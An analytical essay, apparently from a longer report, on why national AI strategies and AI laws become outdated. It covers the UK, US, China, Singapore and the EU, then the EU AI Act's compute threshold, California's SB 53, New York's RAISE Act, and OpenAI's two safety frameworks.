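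A government can monitor its strategy well and still not know when to revise it. Austria tracks 65 measures and had completed 55 of them, which shows that officials carried out the strategy but not whether the measures were still the right ones.

A calendar review can also be missed. Hungary's strategy, which runs from 2020 to 2030, provided for a review every two years. In *Hungary and AI*, a student paper based on public records and interviews with two senior figures in Hungarian AI policy, Ferenczy (2025) found that no review had taken place and that reorganisations of ministries had fragmented the work. The Ministry of Innovation and Technology was responsible for the strategy in 2020, but it isn't among the bodies that the OECD lists as leading Hungarian AI policy. Naming a responsible body, as Zietsman recommends, therefore helps only if someone takes over its duties when it disappears.

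African governments mostly started later. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) scored 20 countries on a twelve-point scale. Over half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached a budget, laws or a monitoring system. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* identifies four countries as early movers. Of these, only Egypt had issued an update by April 2026, five years after its first strategy.

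Zambia's strategy has a much shorter horizon, covering 2024 to 2026, with separate tasks for the first 100 days, the first year and the second year. The Global Center on AI Governance considers the timetable unrealistic because reliable electricity and internet access take much longer to build. A two-year term limits how outdated a strategy can become, but a country that still needs to build power stations also needs a longer plan.

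There is less evidence on foresight, the systematic study of possible futures. In *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, Azin and Zandhessami (2025) mapped the links between governments' aims, foresight methods and policy tools. They found that countries differ notably in how they connect foresight to implementation, and they cite earlier research in which few foresight exercises led to specific measures. But they give their sample as "15-20" strategies, without an exact count of the documents they selected, so their results deserve little weight.

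Researchers can fall behind too. *Strategic AI Governance* (Tjondronegoro, 2024) set out to compare the latest strategies of 14 leading countries, but the newest one it covers dates from November 2021. It uses Singapore's 2019 strategy, although the replacement had been out for ten months. A policymaker who borrowed Singapore's ideas from this comparison would have been copying a plan the country had already replaced.

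Early strategies also gave evaluators little to check. The Brookings Institution, a US think tank, found that they lacked delivery plans, responsibilities and timelines, according to Global Government Forum's *National AI strategies more “aspirational than practical”, report finds* (2020). Newer strategies may have more detail, but Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes (2026), in *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy*, consider it premature to evaluate the policies of the UK, Denmark, France and Singapore because most are so new. If governments replace their strategies every three or four years, evaluators could find each new edition too recent to judge.

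### The United Kingdom

The UK's 2021 AI strategy began to lose its usefulness under the government that wrote it. Within about two years, its passage on long-term risks no longer described what the government was doing about them. In a March 2023 white paper, published two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Conservative government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI and proposed no new law. By November it had hosted an international summit on AI safety and founded the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models.

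Labour won the July 2024 election and published its AI Opportunities Action Plan the following January. Heijmans and colleagues treat the plan as the UK's foundational strategy. It focuses on investment, including a £2 billion programme for data centres, supercomputers and other infrastructure. A strategy has no legal force, so Labour could stop using the old one, which had no single end date.

The 2021 strategy aged worst as a guide to future regulation. Labour's 2024 manifesto departed from the white paper by promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By April 2026, according to Heijmans and colleagues, a bill to set up a central AI Authority was on hold and regulation was "virtually absent". A company that planned around either the white paper or the manifesto had to revise its plans within about two years, although by 2026 regulation was close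 to what the white paper had described.

Labour kept the AI Safety Institute after the change of government but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, during the Munich Security Conference. Heijmans and colleagues infer from the timing that the government wanted to avoid friction with the United States, where "safety" had become associated with policing speech. The institute continued its work on controlling and aligning AI systems and kept Inspect, its software for testing models.

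Computing projects fared worse. In August 2024, a month after taking office, Labour shelved an £800 million supercomputer planned for Edinburgh because the previous government had not set aside the money. In June 2025 it revived the project with up to £750 million. The computing power was still needed in the meantime, and the researchers counting on the machine lost most of a year.

### The United States

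President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Republican platform had promised the revocation in July 2024, so companies and officials had six months to prepare for the possibility. Most of the order's tasks had deadlines within a year, and agencies had finished many of them by then. Trump could stop later work under the order, but the agencies had already hired people, published guidance and gained experience.

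Some of what the order had started also continued. The Commerce Department kept its AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. A pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power kept running, and the July 2025 action plan supported it. Federal agencies kept their chief AI officers because the new administration's guidance required them to.

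The "diffusion" rule was even shorter-lived. Issued in the Biden administration's last week in office, it divided the world into three groups for exports of advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies could buy them almost freely, most other countries faced limits, and countries under US arms embargoes, including China, could buy almost none. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule, arguing that the rule would burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

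Nobody had to obey the limits during those four months, so no foreign government or chip company had shown that they wouldn't work. The new administration disagreed with the trade-off. It wanted more of the world to use American chips, while its predecessor had been more worried about where those chips might end up. Even so, a company planning a data centre in, say, India or Poland during those months had to decide whether to design it around limits that never took effect.

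The Trump administration's documents also differ from one another. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* classifies national strategies by their priorities and places the United States in a growth-oriented group based on the 2025 action plan. The administration's legislative recommendations of March 2026, which are shorter and more targeted, would put the country in a different group. Someone who wants to know American policy therefore has to decide which document to treat as the strategy.

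In June 2026, Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Biden's order had required developers to report safety test results for such models until it was revoked about seventeen months earlier, so the government was again asking for information it had once required. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reported in October that the government had also used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks. A developer that relied on the word "voluntary" would have misjudged its position. The new order also shows that a revoked document can address a need that the next government comes to share.

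### China

China's State Council, its cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. It set aims for three dates.

| Year | Aim | Size of the core AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep up with the most advanced countries | More than 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | Achieve major breakthroughs and lead the world in some areas | More than 400 billion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's main centre of AI innovation | More than 1 trillion yuan |

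China has not replaced the plan. *Strategising AI at the National Level* (2025), an article in Ethos, the journal of Singapore's Civil Service College, still used the 2030 aim to describe Chinese ambitions more than seven years after the plan was released. The plan has lasted partly because the same party and leader have governed throughout, and partly because it left the details to others. Within five months, the industry ministry had issued a three-year action plan with its own targets, which could expire without anyone having to revise the main plan.

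The numerical targets turned out to be modest. Official estimates put China's AI industry above 700 billion yuan in 2024, well past the target for 2025, although the comparison depends on what counts as "core". A target that a country passes easily no longer guides decisions, even if it remains official. It is harder to judge whether China met its aim of leading in some areas. By mid-2026, Chinese developers' open models were only a few months behind the best private ones, and their supporters and critics could each find an area that supported their view.

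Two later developments changed the conditions for carrying out China's 2017 plan. Large language models became the centre of the field, and in October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The plan already called for research on Chinese AI chips, a hedging action in Dewar and colleagues' terms, but it didn't specify what should happen if foreign supplies stopped. The planners could have addressed this, because they had seen the problem on a smaller scale in 2015, when the US government blocked sales of Intel chips to Chinese supercomputing centres.

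In August 2025 the State Council added the "AI Plus" policy, which is mainly about getting people and industries to use AI. It sets targets for new AI devices and agents to reach 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets are less likely than the old revenue targets to become trivially easy to meet. But officials have to decide what counts as using an agent, and a phone maker could help meet the target by adding an assistant that hardly anyone opens.

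### Singapore

Singapore is the clearest case of new capabilities making a strategy obsolete, because the ruling party and broad trade policy stayed the same between its two editions. The 2019 strategy had a 2030 horizon and was built around five national projects, such as planning freight movements and predicting chronic disease. Each project needed its own data and specialised system. The 2023 strategy treats AI as usable in every sector, a change that Ethos describes as "a marked shift". Heijmans and colleagues summarise the new structure as three systems, ten enablers and 15 actions.

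The 2019 strategy rested on the assumption that each useful AI system would be built for a single task. In the terms of Assumption-Based Planning, this assumption was important because the choice of projects depended on it, and vulnerable because researchers were already training language models that could attempt many tasks. A signpost that it was failing would have been a single model performing well at work from several of the priority sectors without special training for each. The strategy could have required the government to reconsider its list of projects once a model did this in three sectors.

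It is less clear when that trigger would have fired. GPT-3 could attempt many tasks in 2020, but it made so many mistakes that a sensible official might have dismissed the trigger as a false alarm. ChatGPT would have been harder to dismiss. Singapore published its second strategy about a year after ChatGPT's release, and the seven EU countries that updated theirs in 2024 did so 13 to 25 months after it. A trigger might therefore have led Singapore to update its strategy between a few months and three years earlier, depending on how strictly officials applied it.

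Much of Singapore's AI programme predates both strategies. Ferenczy traces AI Singapore, the national research programme, to May 2017. It brought together government agencies, universities and companies, and has since served both strategies. Singapore's guidance on AI governance also came earlier, in January 2019.

The Ethos article recommends that national strategies be "dynamic frameworks" that evolve with their surroundings. It proposes no date, condition or responsible office for revising them, so a government could revise its strategy every year or never and still be following the advice.

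### The European Union

The EU kept the same investment target while AI changed rapidly. In its 2018 Coordinated Plan, the European Commission and the member states aimed for €20 billion of public and private investment over 2018–2020, then €20 billion every year for the next decade. They revised the plan in 2021 but did not change the target. In May 2024, the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, called the targets vague and outdated.

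The 2021 revision was an opportunity to fix this. The auditors cite estimates that the gap between American and European AI investment more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion a year. Some of those figures may have come out too late for the revision, but the gap was clearly widening. The revision shows that reopening a document doesn't ensure that anyone reconsiders its important assumptions.

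Nobody was clearly responsible for meeting the target either. The auditors found that the plans never settled how much each country would contribute, that the Commission lacked the tools and information to coordinate them, and that it had no proper system for monitoring the results of its investments. The amount the EU itself spent is also in dispute. Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) reports the auditors' finding that the EU underspent by €600 million because its main research programme started late. The European Commission (2024) replied that it had mobilised more than €3 billion in 2021 and 2022, well above the planned €1 billion a year. The two may have counted different programmes, or money offered rather than money spent, so a reader can't tell from the totals whether the EU was behind schedule or ahead of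 it.

The Commission also defended the 2018 plan as a success because 23 countries had adopted national strategies. That was one of the plan's purposes, but getting a government to publish a strategy is easier than getting companies to invest. The Commission reacted faster in its funding programmes, where it rewrote planned calls for research proposals when generative AI arrived, without waiting for a new strategy. Officials who controlled a budget could respond within an existing programme, while the investment target needed agreement among 27 governments.

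In November 2024, the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states meet, agreed that the 2018 targets "can no longer serve as a benchmark" (*Council Conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024*, 2024). It asked for "future-proof" targets but warned that setting a figure for each country might distort investment.

A fixed sum makes a poor long-term target. If it matches a rival's spending in the first year and that spending then grows by 50% a year, after four years the target is only a fifth of what the rival spends. A target of, for example, half of American investment would adjust automatically, but it would also commit Europe to following an American investment bubble. The EU could instead have kept the €20 billion target and required itself to set a new figure if, for example, American investment doubled.

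The auditors' findings were partly out of date when they appeared. Their audit of research funding ended in 2022 and that of regulation in 2023, so the findings don't cover the new European AI Office or the first AI Factories, which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers designed for AI. The Council of the European Union asked the auditors to follow up.

The European Commission began building a better monitoring system with the OECD in 2023. It published a new strategy, the *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), in April 2025, before the OECD's survey of the 27 governments came out. The OECD policy database's entry *EU AI Continent Action Plan* (2026) now calls this strategy the "parent strategic framework" for most EU work on AI. Governments and the Commission therefore got their most systematic account of the Coordinated Plan after they had moved on from it.

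In the new plan, the Commission sets quarterly deadlines for many actions, which will make delays easy to see. It aims to mobilise €200 billion and plans up to five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 advanced processors each. The number of processors may become as outdated as the old €20 billion figure, because chips improve and private data centres keep growing. In October 2025, the Commission added the Apply AI Strategy to promote the use of AI in industry and the public sector. According to *Apply AI* (2025), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the strategy doesn't introduce further AI legislation.

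Most of the computing and testing facilities carried over. The new AI Factories extend EuroHPC, a supercomputing partnership from 2018, and connect to the testing facilities and innovation hubs that the Commission set up under the older plans. A year after the action plan, The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* reported 19 AI Factories and 13 smaller sites with remote access to them. The auditors had criticised the testing facilities for being slow to start, but the delay may have helped, since facilities that opened in 2024 could account for generative AI from the beginning.

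### What authors could have written in advance

| Document | What ended or reduced its usefulness | Could its authors have written a condition for this? |
|---|---|---|
| UK strategy, 2021 | New capabilities, then a new government | For the capabilities |
| US executive order, 2023 | A new government | Only a review after the election |
| US diffusion rule, 2025 | A new government with a different trade policy | For allies' objections, but not for the new policy |
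| China's plan, 2017 | New capabilities and US chip controls | For both |
| Singapore's strategy, 2019 | New capabilities | Yes |
| EU plans, 2018 and 2021 | New capabilities and much higher investment elsewhere | Yes |

National strategies could have included conditions for new capabilities without predicting ChatGPT. Governments only had to notice that their plans treated AI as a set of specialised tools and describe what evidence would show this was wrong. The UK had the best chance, since it published its strategy fifteen months after GPT-3. The strategy could, for example, have required a report to Parliament once a general-purpose model had ten million British users. That condition would have been met soon after ChatGPT's release. User numbers are a crude measure of ability, but anyone could have checked them.

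Trade and security decisions are harder to plan for, because another government makes them and may want them to be a surprise. A country can still write down what it would do if it lost access to chips, cloud computing or a foreign company's models, whatever the reason. The plan then depends on a loss of supply, which planners can observe, rather than on a foreign president's intentions. The officials who wrote the diffusion rule were making the trade policy themselves. They could have promised to reconsider the limits if enough allies objected, but their successors would still have been free to abolish the rule.

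No condition written into a strategy can make the next government agree with it. But American election dates are known decades ahead, so a strategy can schedule a review for the first few months of each presidential term. The new government could then keep the parts it likes instead of revoking the whole document. It might not, though, because a president who has promised to repeal an order gains more from doing so on the first day than from reviewing it carefully in April.

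Readers can prepare for a change of government better than authors can. A company that relied on Biden's order could have identified which of the order's requirements it would follow anyway. After the Republican platform came out, it could have avoided long contracts for work needed only to meet the others.

These histories can't establish what caused each replacement. In the UK, AI changed in 2022 and 2023, and then the government changed in 2024. Labour might have written a new plan even if ChatGPT had never appeared, since new governments usually want their own. The Conservatives might also have replaced the 2021 strategy if they had won. Singapore replaced its strategy without a change of ruling party, and China kept its plan through the same technological changes, so neither factor has the same effect everywhere. Officials' explanations help only a little, because new technology is a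 more respectable reason to give for starting again than dislike of the previous government.

They also can't show that better documents would have led to better decisions. None of the five governments had a capability trigger that it then obeyed or ignored, so there is nothing to compare with the plans that lacked one. If Singapore had reopened its strategy in 2020, it might have moved early into general-purpose AI, or it might have spent heavily on methods that became obsolete before 2023. Hungary's missing reviews show that a government can fail to carry out a review it committed to in writing, but we can't estimate how often that happens from one country.

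### Do institutions last longer than targets?

In most of these cases, organisations with staff and equipment outlasted the related strategy documents. A new minister can simply drop an investment target, but closing a research institute means dismissing people, breaking contracts and explaining to users why a service has gone. Even a government that dislikes its predecessor's policy may find the staff useful for its own, as both the British and American governments did with their AI safety institutes.

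The evidence is weaker than a list of surviving institutions suggests, because people tend to forget the ones that didn't survive. The Office for AI, which published the UK's 2021 strategy, no longer exists as a separate unit. The Edinburgh supercomputer was cancelled before it was built, whereas EuroHPC already had working machines and the support of many governments when the EU changed its strategy. A promised institution may be no safer than a target until it has staff, a budget and people who would complain if it closed.

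An institution can also give up its original purpose to survive. An institute that drops "safety" from its name may do the same work, or it may gradually stop examining anything its government finds awkward. Someone who had relied on the UK's 2023 institute to examine bias in AI systems, for example, would need to check whether the renamed one still did so. Institutions can therefore become outdated much as documents do, and they have no changelog to show what has changed.

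Modest aims also last, sometimes because they require little. China's 2017 plan is the oldest document here still in use, partly because its industry targets were easy to exceed and its broader aims were hard to disprove. The EU's €20 billion target became outdated, but it gave auditors something definite to criticise, and their criticism helped persuade ministers to ask for a new one. If the EU plan had promised only "substantial" investment, it would still be accurate, but the auditors would have had a much weaker case.

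A government could combine the two by having its strategy state the purpose of a target and name a permanent body that must publish a new figure every year, or sooner if a trigger is crossed. A statistics office or an audit court would suit this job better than an AI unit inside a ministry, because it is less likely to disappear in a reorganisation and has less reason to choose a figure the minister can easily meet.

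## Laws that schedule their own revision

An office can ignore an instruction in a strategy without breaking the law, but a legislature can make updates a legal duty. It can also decide in advance who may change a rule and what happens if nobody does. The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York all attempt this, using methods much older than AI regulation.

### Four devices

The simplest device is a review on a fixed date. A sunset clause goes further and ends a law, or part of one, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Or legislators can give a government body the power to change a number or a list without a new law. They can also write only the aim into the law and leave the detail to a code of practice or a technical standard, which is easier to amend.

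| Device | Main advantage | Main drawback | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | Everyone knows when it is due | The legislature can ignore the findings | The old rule stays |
| Sunset clause | Forces a decision | Deadlock can end a rule that still works | The rule ends |
| Delegated power | Quicker than passing a law | Officials may never use it | The old number stays |
| Code or standard | Technical experts can revise it | Often has less legal force, and may be late | The old detail stays, or there is none |

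Only the sunset clause removes a rule when nobody acts. This suits a restriction that would do harm once out of date, but it is risky for a safeguard. A company that dislikes a safety rule with a sunset clause only has to delay the renewal, but under a calendar review it would have to persuade legislators to change the law.

Article 97 of the EU's AI Act gave the European Commission delegated powers for five years from 1 August 2024. This is the Act's closest equivalent to a sunset clause, but the powers continue for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must report on the powers beforehand, which reminds legislators to reconsider them, though a deadlock leaves the powers in place.

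### A search of American regulation

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that had committed in advance to re-examine a rule and had gathered new evidence to do so. Presidents of both parties had been ordering agencies to review old rules since 1978, but almost none of these efforts left a public account of the results. The exception was a 90-day review under President George H. W. Bush in 1992. The researchers found 11 candidates in a summary of that review, which covered nearly 40 agencies. They found 12 more by asking lawyers and officials, and added nine government-wide measures, for a total of 32.

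The researchers first checked whether each initiative had happened and had changed the substance of any rules. More than half failed this check. Six of those were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that anyone had kept any of them. Some of the remaining agencies had changed rules without new evidence, while others had gathered evidence but left the rules alone. For example, the highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used them to adjust a rule.

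Five programmes passed, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. The air pollution programme was the most developed. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its health standards every five years. The agency often missed the deadline and began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to. But the reviews changed what the agency measured as well as the limits it set. It started with total airborne particles, moved to those under 10 micrometres and later added a limit for those under 2.5, because research had linked the smaller ones more strongly to illness. AI regulators will need to replace their measures too, since developers' tests keep losing their value.

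In most of the five successful programmes, someone outside the agency had imposed the review, as Congress did for air pollution. All five also separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided whether to change the rule. In aviation, for example, one body investigates crashes and another certifies aircraft. This separation makes it harder for officials to shape the evidence to fit a decision they have already made.

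McCray and colleagues can't show that these features made the programmes work, because they didn't report how many failed programmes had the same features. Their search was informal, and they counted drug safety even though they considered the existing programme weak and the stronger version was largely a 2006 proposal. Still, none of the six promised review cycles led to a confirmed review, which is a bad sign for any law that relies on a date alone. Reviews also need money. Scientists used to review human nutrition standards about every five years, but after the programme lost its core funding in 1995, they did so only when someone found sponsors.

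Oye and Petersen later sat on the scientific committee of a 2016 conference about the approach. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) lists sessions on self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine, so people were discussing the idea for new technologies years before legislators wrote the current AI laws.

### How the EU can update its AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities could have a very large impact. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page presumes a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

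A developer can contest the presumption. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold, but may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. Meeting the threshold therefore puts the burden of argument on the developer but doesn't settle the outcome. An outdated threshold does less harm under this rule than it would in a law that treated the threshold as final.

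The Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art as algorithms and hardware improve. The Act doesn't specify a date or a measurable condition for doing so, and the threshold was still 10²⁵ in the version of 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Article 112* page sets out a timetable for other parts of the Act.

| Due | What the Commission must assess |
|---|---|
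| Every year | The lists of high-risk uses and banned practices |
| August 2028, then every four years | Transparency duties, supervision and new areas of high-risk use |
| August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act |
| August 2031 | How well authorities have enforced the Act |

A list on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes 18 evaluation tasks between 2025 and 2031. None of the reviews in the table is specifically about the compute threshold, which is probably the part of the Act that will become outdated fastest. The first review certain to cover it is the 2029 review of the whole Act. Adding the threshold to the yearly review would have taken little extra work.

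The Act also only partly separates the job of gathering evidence from the job of changing the rules. The Commission gathers the evidence, decides whether the threshold is out of date and writes the amendment. The scientific panel can warn the Commission about a particular model, but the Commission decides how to respond.

Much of the detail is in a code of practice for general-purpose models, which explains how developers can assess risks, protect their models and report to the authorities. The Commission also publishes guidelines on who has to comply. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the final guidelines of July 2025 with a working paper from earlier that year and finds that the Commission had already changed its position on several points. The law firm expects further changes as the technology develops. The Commission can make these changes without a vote in Parliament, which is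 quick but leaves companies less certain about next year's rules.

### What the EU changed in 2026

The biggest changes so far came through ordinary legislation. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The duties for sensitive uses such as hiring now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices begin on 2 August 2028.

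The EU had fixed the starting date in the law but left the technical detail to standards bodies, which were late. Many countries had also not set up the authorities meant to enforce the rules. Parliament adopted its position on the postponement on 16 June 2026, 47 days before the original starting date. Companies that had gambled on a delay were better off than those that had prepared on time and spent money earlier than necessary, and the gamblers may do the same in 2027.

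Alternatively, the law could start such duties a fixed time after the standards are published, for example twelve months, so that the date would move automatically if the standards were late. But companies help write technical standards, and some might work slowly to delay the duties, so the law would also need to set a latest start date.

The postponement also exempts more products. If a company has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling that system without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. Developers of systems for sensitive uses now have 16 more months to bring products to market under this exception. The exception gives them a reason to leave an old design alone, even when a newer one would be safer.

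The same law bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent ("nudification") and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's timeline. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council mention the Act's requirement to keep the list of banned practices under review, but they also cite the widespread use of such systems, which might have led to a ban even without a review clause.

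A review could not have added the nudification ban by itself, because the Commission's delegated powers don't extend to the list of banned practices. Elected legislators should vote on bans, because a ban restricts people's freedom more than a change in a reporting threshold does. But this means a ban that addresses a newly discovered danger has to wait for their vote. The nudification ban took less than a year from the Commission's original proposal, which is fast for the EU but long enough for several new generations of AI models to appear.

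The amendment also made codes of practice less formal by removing the Commission's power to approve them through a binding legal act, on the grounds that the codes have limited legal effect. A developer can still rely on a code that the authorities consider adequate, but following it doesn't create a legal presumption that the developer has obeyed the Act. This should make codes easier to revise, but it also makes them weaker evidence of compliance.

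### Why a compute threshold ages in two directions

President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act use the order's threshold. GPT-4 was trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is twice the EU threshold but a fifth of the American one. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate how many models exceed either threshold.

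Both thresholds become less useful as methods improve, but whether to raise or lower them depends on their purpose. A regulator who wants to catch models with a certain dangerous ability has to lower the threshold. One who wants to single out the leading models has to raise it, because the leaders use more training compute each year.

Suppose that in August 2024 a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute identified both the models with a given ability and the leading models. If better methods cut the compute needed for that ability to a third each year, and the leading models use three times as much compute each year, then by August 2025 the first purpose would need a threshold of about 3 × 10²⁴ and the second a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵.

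| August | To catch the same ability | To catch only the leading models |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 8.1 × 10²⁶ |

The two figures differ by a factor of 81 after two years and by more than 6,500 after four. The rates are rough, and the largest training runs may not have grown this steadily. But the Commission can't tell whether 10²⁵ is too high or too low until it decides what the number is for. The Act doesn't settle this, since it bases the classification on a model's abilities but also says the threshold should reflect the state of the art.

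The definition in California's SB 53 is meant to cover models at the frontier, which is a reason to raise its threshold over time. The Legislature acknowledged that this leaves a gap, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may also pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

Compute spent after training also weakens the measure. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 20% of its attempts, and a program can check whether an answer is right. If the developer lets the model make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The system is far more capable, but its training compute hasn't changed, so neither threshold accounts for the difference. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers can have a similar effect.

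LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) adds distillation and reinforcement learning to the list of problems. SB 53 addresses part of this by counting the operations used in any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that a developer applies to an earlier model toward its threshold. It doesn't mention the operations a larger model uses to generate a smaller model's training data. A developer could therefore argue that a distilled model with dangerous abilities is well below the threshold.

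Training compute is still a reasonable way to decide who has to report to the government, because developers can estimate it before training starts, but it is a poor way to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The EU sets a compute threshold and can also designate models below it, which is better than using a threshold alone.

### What California and New York require

Both states require developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The table compares SB 53 with the amended RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

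| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Company reviews its framework | At least once a year | At least once a year |
| Company publishes a material change and its reasons | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| State reports on whether to update the law | Yearly from January 2027 | Yearly from January 2028 |

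The framework must also describe how the company updates it, including "any criteria that trigger updates". The law requires a company to disclose any such criteria it has, but doesn't require it to create them.

These laws require what was previously the best voluntary practice, publishing changes with reasons. But as DLA Piper (2025) points out, SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification". A company that treats a dropped duty as a clarification, as Anthropic once did, might decide it owed no explanation. SB 53 also allows 30 days to publish, so a company could weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and give its reasons four weeks later. Neither law requires good reasons or prevents a company from weakening its framework.

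The penalties are relatively small. In the earlier example, a pause cost a company $500 million, so a $1 million fine for breaking the promise would hardly affect its decision. A public lawsuit by the state might do more damage. But once a company can be fined for breaking a promise, its lawyers have a reason to keep the promise vague or leave it out.

Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology recommends new definitions and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. Like the successful American programmes, this separates learning from changing the rules. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify that it does. The process is slow. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and a law passed that year would normally take effect in January 2028, 27 months after the governor signed SB 53.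 If methods improve threefold a year, developers will by then need about a twelfth of the compute they needed at signing to produce the same ability.

New York gives officials more power. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will recommend changes to the law. It can also write rules to carry out the current law and consider further reporting requirements. The office can react faster than a legislature, but it will be judging its own rules.

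Like the EU, New York rewrote its law before the main duties applied. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 while objecting that it lacked "adequate specificity". She and the legislature had already agreed on changes, which she signed in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the changes cut the maximum penalties by 90% and replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue figure. A revenue threshold doesn't become outdated when algorithms improve, but it lets a small company with a dangerous model avoid most of the duties.

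### Two documents about the same risks

Legislators based these laws partly on the companies' voluntary policies, and the companies responded by writing separate documents for legal compliance. GovAI notes that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, and that Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports seem to contain much the same information as the reports California and the EU expect.

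OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and a public summary of the one the company maintains under the EU code. It overlaps with the older Preparedness Framework but differs from it on important points.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach, which may go beyond the law | Legal duties in California and the EU |
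| Levels of danger | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| Manipulation of people | Dropped in 2025 | Included, but "exploratory" |
| Response to the highest level of hacking ability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Don't deploy unless the remaining risk is acceptable |

Both documents define the highest level of hacking ability in almost the same way, so the model that OpenAI called Critical in September would presumably also be in Tier 3. For such a model, one document requires OpenAI to halt, while the other sets a condition for release. The Preparedness Framework also indicates that OpenAI no longer tracks manipulation as a severe risk, but the newer document indicates that it does.

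Keeping the documents apart makes sense. If a company's most ambitious promises were in its legal framework, it could be fined for missing them and would probably promise less. OpenAI can also revise the Preparedness Framework as its research develops without changing the text that regulators rely on.

The legal document also has better rules for staying current. OpenAI must assess it at least every 12 months and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold", the assumptions that Dewar and colleagues wanted planners to write down. For models under the EU Act, it must update its risk report if it has reasonable grounds to believe the basis for accepting the risk has been seriously undermined. It also checks every six months whether the risk reports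 for its most capable models need an update. OpenAI judges when these conditions apply, but it has committed to a revision trigger, and the law seems to be the reason.

However, these rules don't clearly cover OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which makes the stronger promises. California can fine OpenAI for breaking its official framework, but the order to halt is in the Preparedness Framework. A state lawyer could argue that the two belong together, since OpenAI writes that both describe its practices, but no court has decided the question. The outdated sentence saying that OpenAI has no Critical models is also in the Preparedness Framework, outside the yearly assessment. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. But it doesn't specify whether a company has to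 correct a statement that was true when published.

Legislators could fix much of this without forcing companies to merge their documents. They could require a company with more than one safety document to state which takes precedence, and to correct all of them within the same 30-day deadline when a fact changes.
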